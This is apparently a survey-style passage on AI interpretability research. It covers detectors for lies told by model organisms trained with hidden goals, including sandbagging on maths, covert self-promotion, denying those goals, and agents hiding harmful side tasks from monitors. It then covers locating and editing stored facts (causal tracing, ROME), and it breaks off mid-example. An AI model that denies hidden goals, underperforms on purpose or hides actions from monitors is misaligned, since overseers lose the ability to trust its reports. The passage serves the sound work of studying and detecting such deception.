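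Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to this research. They distinguish kinds of deception using a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for this last kind, and they want detectors for it because a strategic deceiver might also try to defeat ordinary behavioural tests.

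A single example rarely shows whether misleading behaviour is planned or habitual. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model described applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, and the monitor did not catch this. The model may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further experiments could settle it.

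Many researchers avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements the model believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that some "deception" probes are effectively lie detectors of this kind because of the data they were trained on. Ignoring intent simplifies the labelling, but researchers still have to show what the model believes. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change a model's belief, so a model that gives contradictory answers to different prompts may be honest both times.

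### Evidence of belief

Researchers can look for evidence of a model's belief in its behaviour in other situations, in its activations, or in the way it was trained. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly round-up of papers, describes a framework that combines behaviour and activations to measure how closely an implanted fact resembles ordinary knowledge. The framework tests whether the model applies the fact in indirectly related contexts, whether the fact survives challenges, and whether linear probes classify it as true. The probe test is little help for evaluating a lie detector, because it would use one probe to check another.

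Another approach is to undo the training that taught the model to conceal its secret, then see whether it reveals the secret. But Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that audits based on fine-tuning can accidentally erase the deceptive behaviour they are supposed to measure.

All of these approaches are circular in a way that Cooney and colleagues describe. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it asserts is itself a kind of lie detection, so if an organism's belief has been verified, some method can already detect its lies. Detectors may do better on such organisms than on a model that conceals its beliefs from every available method.

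Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence of belief for most of them. The developers of three families had not tried to verify the models' beliefs. Many of the organisms were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. Even without training to have a hidden goal, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

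### Thirteen organisms and a translation test

Cooney and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, then built their own organisms from seven hidden behaviours and two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters. They dropped one of the 14 combinations because it did not lie consistently enough, which left 13 organisms. The model assumes that the user is a woman in one behaviour and a man in another. In a third, it deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. In the other four, it invents citations about AI safety, subtly promotes itself, steers users away from anything that harms animals, or gives uncritical praise to Anthropic researchers.

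For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a prompt describing what the model should do and how it should deny doing it. They recorded the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and trained the organism on the edited responses without the prompt. The training data included the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. When a user asks one of the gender organisms whether it knows the user's gender, its reasoning includes the fact that the user is female, but it answers that it does not know.

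The organism might only be repeating that reasoning from its training, so the researchers set tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. One task was to translate a text beginning "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. French uses "allée" if the speaker is a woman and "allé" if the speaker is a man. An organism trained to assume a female user used "allée".

On tasks like this, the gender organisms acted on their assumption in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. The male-user organism from *Liars' Bench* did so in 49% of cases, and an earlier female-user organism assumed that the user was male in 23%. The comparison slightly favours the new organisms, because an assumption counted if it appeared in either the answer or the reasoning, and the earlier ones don't write out reasoning. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of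 new maths questions, some of them disguised as puzzles. The researchers did not run these tests on the other four behaviours, so for seven of the 13 organisms the evidence of belief comes mainly from the chain of thought.

### Did-You-Lie probes and three other detectors

The four detectors Cooney and colleagues compared included the Goldowsky-Dill probe, which was trained on honest and deceptive instructions. Another detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its reply and classified the reply from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". A third was a separate language model that read the transcript, including the chain of thought, and judged whether the reply was a lie.

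The fourth, the Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe, was new. It reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to the question "Did you lie in the last message?" To train it, the researchers asked models which country a city is in, with prompts telling them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The probe can't rely on the word "No" alone, because models say it after both honest replies and denied lies.

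The researchers first tested the detectors on prompted lies about trivia in 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For the judge, some of this trend may reflect which models write out their reasoning. It scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning and are also among the least capable in the set.

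The detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

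The DYL probe performed best on balanced accuracy. But it had the same AUROC on the organisms as the Goldowsky-Dill probe, so the difference between the two came from their thresholds. The Goldowsky-Dill threshold, set using ordinary Alpaca replies, was in the wrong place for these denials.

These drops don't all have the same cause. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the prompt for the gender secret without training it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so both failed on this kind of lie even when it came from a prompt. The DYL probe scored 0.85, so its lower scores on the trained gender organisms probably come from the training and not from the kind of lie.

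The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, but the study's design favoured it. To verify beliefs, the researchers kept only lies whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief, and the judge read that same chain of thought. If the reasoning includes the user's gender and the answer denies knowing it, the judge only has to detect the contradiction. The score doesn't show how well the judge would do on a model whose reasoning doesn't include such beliefs.

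### Training on 163,016 transcripts

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports much better results on some of the same organisms. It distinguishes two kinds of lie. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the text, as when an assistant reads that a test failed and reports that it passed. Recognising an introspective falsehood requires knowing what the model believes, as when a model falsely denies having a hidden goal. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label, and the labels apply to any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mainly on contextual falsehoods and tested whether the probes could also detect introspective ones.

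The Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS) dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters of them are existing conversations with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and these cover every combination of answers.

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| True | No | Yes |
| False | Yes | Yes |
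| False | No | No |

To find the lies here, a probe has to use both whether the first answer was false and whether the reply was "Yes".

The researchers trained four types of probe, each reading six layers of the model. The simplest fits a linear classifier to each layer at the last token and averages the six scores. Another replaces each linear classifier with a small neural network. The other two also combine information across all the tokens in the final question and answer. The larger of these, the axial probe, is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and between layers. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it has about 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the linear classifiers.

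To test a reply, they usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in each possible answer in turn. If f is the probe's score for a falsehood, the final score is

f(transcript + "Yes") − f(transcript + "No").

If the topic makes both versions look equally suspicious, the subtraction cancels that out.

Hollinsworth and colleagues first tried the probes on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In some runs, the agent's instructions also gave it a harmful side task to hide from the user. On two collections of such tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 for detecting steps taken after the side task began. The best language-model monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or instructions, scored 0.977 and 0.976.

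The activations also contain information from the agent's instructions, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that a side task had been assigned. Detecting the assignment alone would not produce these scores, because steps before the side task began counted as innocent. In the first collection, about 65% of the innocent steps for the largest Qwen model came from runs without a side task. A probe that detected only the assignment would rank these steps correctly and do no better than chance on the rest, giving an AUROC of about 0.83.

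Results on the first collection kept improving with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. The variety of sources mattered less once the dataset was large. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This may help explain why earlier attempts to improve probes by adding a few more kinds of lie gave mixed results.

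Most of the FIBS data are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning. In November, FAR.AI followed up with *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several domains. *SynthDeception* tests both the FIBS probes and probes trained on the new scenarios, using models of different sizes. These scenarios are also synthetic, so they cover more situations but add no examples of lies that arose on their own.

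### Lies that a transcript cannot reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues used three tests of introspective falsehoods. In the first, they kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. When the model switched, they counted its new answer as contrary to its belief. But the hint may have changed the model's belief, which is the problem Smith and colleagues raised. A follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint partly avoids this problem. If the model switched, "yes" is false, whatever the model now believes about the original question.

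The axial probe's AUROC was close to 1 on all but the smallest models. With a threshold set on FIBS data, the probe caught 53–97% of the lies and wrongly flagged 0–7% of the honest answers. Thresholds set the same way failed on the two models with the fewest active parameters, where the two multi-token probes flagged 20–97% of honest answers.

The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often give false answers. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The labels are weaker here because a language model assigned them by judging whether each answer was true, without evidence of what the tested model believed. A probe might separate true answers from false ones by recognising the style of an official position.

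The third test used seven of the AI Security Institute's behaviours, only in the newer Qwen version, and one organism that FAR.AI built. The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden goal, which it falsely denied, and about the other organisms' goals, which it could honestly deny. The same question about animal welfare leads to a lie from one organism and an honest denial from the others, so a probe that reacted only to the topic couldn't do well on all of them. The researchers kept lies whose chain of thought revealed the goal, then removed the chain of thought before applying the probes.

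The third column of the table shows a simpler method that uses the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" when it is asked whether it responded truthfully.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, model's own probabilities | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
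| Praises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, but it did little better than chance on the maths organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation contains no maths. When they put a maths question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

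That rise could also have come from the probe detecting earlier misbehaviour, even if the organism's belief about its goal was unchanged. In the new test, every lie followed an example of the hidden behaviour, while the honest denials followed questions from other organisms' domains.

The argument about belief is also an example of the circularity. These lies had passed the chain-of-thought check, with reasoning that described the organism as trained to underperform. If researchers can still explain a missed lie by saying that the organism didn't believe it had the goal, a low score is no longer clear evidence against the probe.

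### A goal that depends on the user

FAR.AI's model organism recommends Bird Labs, a fictional provider of computing power, but only when a line in its instructions identifies the user as an enterprise customer. In tests, it recommended Bird Labs in response to 158 of 159 relevant questions from enterprise customers and none from free users. It denied having a goal of recommending Bird Labs to both kinds of user.

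The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers almost perfectly. For free users, its AUROC was 0.75 and it flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, its denials are honest and the probe should not flag them. Cooney and colleagues' definition of lying supports this reading, since it requires a model to hold the contrary belief in the same context.

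An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would find no lie, even though the model would still promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that probing a model may reveal nothing if its harmful persona isn't active at the time.

### Comparing probes with the model's own answers

The method in the table's third column needs no probe. After the question "Did you respond truthfully?", it calculates

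log p("No") − log p("Yes").

Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 10% after a lie and 1% after an honest answer. It would answer "Yes" both times, but the lie would score higher, at about −2.2 compared with −4.6 for the honest answer.

Across the eight organisms, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe, so reading the activations added nothing at the median. The model's own probabilities did much better on the two gender organisms, while the probe did better on invented citations and praise for Anthropic researchers. In the agent tests, the best probe caught more of the harmful steps at a 1% false-positive rate. The Aletheia's Quest competition offers some support for the simpler approach. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of the track that allowed access to a model's internals scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

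A model could learn to give the same probabilities whether or not it had lied, and it might also learn to evade a probe. Neither study trained its models against the detectors, so the results don't show which method would be harder to evade.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different measures. The AI Security Institute's headline results are balanced accuracies at a fixed threshold, while FAR.AI's are AUROCs. On the seven behaviours both groups tested, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, not far above the DYL probe's 0.65. The comparison is rough because the questions and thresholds differed, but this gap is much smaller than the one between the headline results.

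*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a low false-positive rate. Its probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8% of these reports at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared AUROCs directly, using honest answers to control questions as the negative cases. The single-layer figures are ranges across four layers.

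| Organisms | DYL probe | Single-layer linear probe trained on FIBS | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare, praise, citations, self-promotion | about 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| User's gender | about 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Maths | about 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

In this comparison, the FIBS probes were applied to text that included the chain of thought. In every lie, the reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so the probes could detect the contradiction between the reasoning and the denial, much as the judge did. These lies fit Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition of contextual falsehoods. In their main test, which removed the reasoning, the axial probe's median on the same seven organisms was 0.90. Scores for the two gender organisms fell the most, from an average of 0.95 to about 0.82. The two tests also differed in their honest answers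 and follow-up questions, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole change.

The type of probe explains some of the remaining gap. At the best layer, a linear probe trained on FIBS reached 0.86, about 0.11 above the DYL probe, and the axial probe added roughly another 0.09. At the worst layer, the linear probe did no better than the DYL probe. The researchers chose the best layer using the test data, so 0.11 is probably an overestimate of the contribution from factors other than the probe's design. They did not separate the effects of the training data, the questions and the choice of tokens. The DYL results are also averages over two versions of Qwen, while FAR.AI used only the newer one.

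A simple probe may be enough. In the main test, linear classifiers averaged over six layers had a median AUROC of 0.90 across all eight organisms, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. Using several layers and a follow-up question may matter more than giving the probe millions of parameters.

### The weak and strong hopes for lie detection

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one source of evidence among many in an audit, where it can help even if it responds to misbehaviour in general instead of lying. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is a less than 5% chance the model believes it has a hidden goal. A developer could use such a claim to argue that the model is safe. Cooney and colleagues tested their own detectors and found that the detectors fell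 far short of the strong hope.

A simple calculation with FAR.AI's results shows why the weak hope is more realistic. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a particular hidden goal. The model denies it, and a detector with a 2% false-positive rate raises no flag. If the detector catches a share d of such lies, the chance that the model has the goal is now

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8 × 0.98).

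With the axial probe's median detection rate of 40% across the eight organisms, the probability falls only from 20% to about 13%. The probability stays above 19% if the model is like the maths organism, where the probe caught 5% of lies, and falls to about 1.5% if the model is like the Bird Labs organism. The auditor doesn't know which of these the model resembles. Getting the probability below 5% would take a detection rate of about 79% on the model being audited. Asking more questions would help only if the probe didn't keep missing the same kind of lie.

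A flag is more informative. With the same 40% detection rate, it would raise the probability from 20% to about 83%, enough to justify a closer investigation. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using denials they already knew to be honest, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. The ranking can fail too. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, all five linear probes tested ranked honest replies above lies on at least one dataset unlike their training data.

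## Locating where a model stores a fact

Researchers search models for individual facts as well as for general properties of statements, such as truth and deception. When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", the answer isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers who study recall split a fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (the city it is in) and an attribute (Paris). They try to find which weights link the three and how the model gets from that link to its output.

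### MLP blocks as key-value memories

MLP blocks are an obvious place to look because they contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each block works like a memory. Leaving out a constant term, the block's output for an input vector x is

MLP(x) = Σ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ,

with one term for each neuron. The key kᵢ is the neuron's input weights, and x·kᵢ measures how well the input matches it. In the model they studied, the function f turns negative matches into zero. The value vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the output when its key matches. If x scores 2 against the first key and −1 against the second, the block outputs 2v₁ and ignores v₂. A neuron could store the Eiffel Tower's location if its key matched mentions of the tower and its value made "Paris" more likely.

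To see what real keys match, the researchers took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key. In the lower layers the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

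The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared its top word with the word that followed the key's best-matching passage. In the upper layers, the two agreed up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons don't have such a direct link. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. So even if MLP blocks store "Paris", they probably don't store it in a single entry.

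Researchers still use the key-value description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each neuron's value as a feature vector and finds these features almost as easy to interpret as those of a sparse autoencoder.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that a handful of neurons express each fact. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored every MLP neuron by its contribution to the right answer:

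score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα.

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of the neuron's activation, and P′ is the derivative of P. The integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. The researchers kept high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but the number means little because they had adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Their interventions are better evidence. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2%. The selected neurons were also fairly specific, since two facts with different relations shared almost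 none, though two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 on average.

A 29% reduction would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which would often leave the same answer on top. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this a central objection. They ran the same search for grammar instead of facts and found one BERT neuron for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these". The search narrowed grammar down to a few neurons about as well as it did facts, and those neurons were in the same upper layers. But switching them off reversed BERT's ranking of a grammatical and an ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases.

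Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word isn't grammatically plural, but it usually comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons store patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. Whether such patterns count as knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but the small effects are a problem on any definition, because switching off a neuron that held a fact should do more to stop the model from stating it. Dai and colleagues also looked only at neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, and those neurons may help to express an answer that other parts of the model have already retrieved.

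### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every token and layer of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
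3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one activation, at one token and layer, to its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If P is the probability of "Paris" in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

Suppose the probability is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, for a total effect of 0.75. Restoring the activation at "Tower" in layer 15 raises it to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.35, or about 47% of the total. Restoring the activation at "is" in the same layer raises it only to 0.06, an indirect effect of 0.01. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the model carries the information needed for its prediction.

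Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15 of 48. Activations at the prompt's last token in the final layers were also influential, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

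A peak doesn't show that the fact is stored there, because the restored activation at "Tower" might already include "Paris" or might only identify the Eiffel Tower, with later layers retrieving the city. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring activations again while fixing the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. This suggests that the MLP blocks in the middle layers turn a recognised subject into information about it.

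Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks recall the subject's properties and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this by editing a middle MLP layer, but later researchers also changed facts by editing layers that tracing had not identified. Niu and colleagues found that this division between MLP blocks and attention disappeared when they traced grammar and was absent for many individual facts. A map averaged over 1,000 facts may therefore describe individual facts poorly.

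### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information moves through the model. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. In their account, early MLP blocks first add many associations to the vector at "Tower", perhaps "France" and "iron" as well as "Paris". Information about the relation then moves to the prompt's last token, where the model will answer. Finally, attention at the last token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Tower".

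To test the first step, they treated the subject's vector at each layer as if it were the model's final output and read off the 50 highest-ranked words. They measured what share of those words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Removing the updates from ten consecutive early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%. Reading a middle layer this way is only approximate, because the model never uses that vector as an output.

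For the second step, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen tokens across several consecutive layers. Blocking the tokens that express the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, and blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, regardless of which came first in the sentence.

To test the third step, extraction, the researchers checked whether an attention block's update to the last token, read as a word, already matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. Just before extraction, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates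 instead of copying the top one. Extraction also depended on the first step. Replacing the subject's vector with a version from an early layer made extraction up to 50% less frequent.

The account leaves out nearly a third of GPT-2's answers, for which no attention update matched the final word. Each attention block consists of several units called heads, each with its own weights. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions, some head's weights already linked the subject to the attribute. This weakens the idea that only MLP blocks store facts, since the model might keep part of the link between the tower and Paris in attention.

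*Summing Up the Facts* describes recall as the sum of four independent mechanisms, each of which may be too weak to produce the answer alone. That would help explain why removing one component often makes an answer less likely without changing it.

The relative importance of MLP and attention blocks also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP blocks play a key role in recall in GPT-type models, but that Qwen-based models depend more on attention. Naseem's survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), still places factual knowledge primarily in MLP layers, citing the work on key-value memories and causal tracing. The Qwen result is a reason to test whether this holds for a newer model rather than assume it does.

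### The attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup

None of this explains how MLP blocks turn the tokens of a name into a fact about the person. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out the algorithm neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from basketball, baseball and American football and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

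In the first stage, the team found that attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's token, five MLP blocks look up the sport, and a linear probe can then read it. After the team removed almost everything else from this part of the model, the reduced version still identified the sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

The five blocks have to respond to combinations of names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that says nothing about a Michael Duncan. One neuron can detect a combination by computing

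max(0, m + j − 1),

where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

The simplest hypothesis was that many such neurons work in parallel, each serving several athletes and retrieving everything the model knows about them. Three results from the team at Google DeepMind contradict it. Cutting the connections between the five blocks did significant damage, so later blocks build on earlier ones. Each of nine facts about Michael Jordan depended on mostly different neurons. The neurons that directly affected the answer did only about 23% of the combining, so most of it must have happened earlier.

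The second hypothesis was that the early blocks give each full name a code unrelated to its parts, and later blocks look up the code. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance, 33%, until the lookup begins. But its accuracy was already about 50% before the first of the five blocks and rose fairly smoothly from there. The blocks also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure coding would not require. They did make names that share a part look less alike, as the hypothesis predicts. A weaker version may therefore be right, but the team found that version extremely hard to falsify.

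One neuron had a fairly clear role. It separated baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89, and removing it raised the model's average error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

The team essentially gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. They suspect there may be little more to find, because the link between a name and a sport is arbitrary. Modular addition follows a rule that researchers can recognise in the weights, but no such rule links athletes to their sports, and training can compress these facts in ways that have no simple description. The team recommends treating the early layers as a black box and studying what the resulting vectors represent and how later layers use them, which is close to a targeted search. However, 1,500 facts may have been too few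 to reveal the algorithm in the five blocks, which contain about 50,000 neurons, and other kinds of fact may have more structure.

### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

All these experiments look for facts the model can state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts it can't. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one:

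K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. If a probe gives a higher K than any score based on outputs, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The third column is the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked.

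| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", yet the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

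Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every kind of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was right and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

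The probe had an advantage over the output-based scores, which involved no training, because it learned from labelled answers to questions about the same four relations. Some of the gap may reflect what the probe learned from this training, such as what the name of a record label tends to look like. But a simple preference for likely answers can't explain the 7.2%. The correct examples in the probe's training were answers the model had ranked as most likely, so a probe that just favoured likely answers would have put the missing ones near the bottom.

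The probe also reads the activations after the model has processed a candidate answer, so it tests whether the model can recognise an answer, which may be easier than recalling one. The "True" scores have the same advantage, and they were the best output-based scores throughout. For Llama they came close to the probe, which suggests that, when given the right answer and asked about it, Llama can confirm much of what it fails to recall. A search that reads only the vector at "Tower" could miss a fact that the model can recognise but not recall.

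Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever the samples had missed it, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

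## Rewriting a stored fact

If particular weights link the Eiffel Tower to Paris, changing them should make the model put the tower in another city. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes one change to one layer. They meant it as a tool for studying how models store facts, but it helped start research on correcting models without retraining them.

### How ROME works

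ROME changes a single matrix, W, which turns the neuron activations in a middle MLP block into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat the whole list of activations as one key, k, and the output Wk as its value, instead of giving each neuron its own key.

To move the tower to Rome, they need a key for the tower and a value for Rome. For the key k*, they run the model on 50 short random passages that each end in "Eiffel Tower", and average the neuron activations at the name's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name. For the value v*, they search for an output that, when substituted at that token, makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower. The new matrix is

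W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The vector v* − Wk* is the correction, the difference between the output the researchers want for the tower and the one W gives now. C summarises the keys already in use. It is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it is large in directions that many existing keys share. The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ measures how well an input matches the new key, giving less weight to those crowded directions. The denominator sets the scale so that k* gets exactly the full correction. For any other key k, the new output is

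W′k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The number s is the share of the correction that the edit adds to the output for k. The method is called "rank-one" because the edit moves every output along the same line, v* − Wk*.

Suppose W and C are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, so W initially maps every key to itself. Let k* = (1,0) and v* = (0,1). The correction is (−1,1) and the denominator is 1, so W′ has rows (0,0) and (1,1). The third column of the table shows the result. The last column shows the result if C instead comes from a sample that contains (0.6,0.8) nine times and the other two keys once each.

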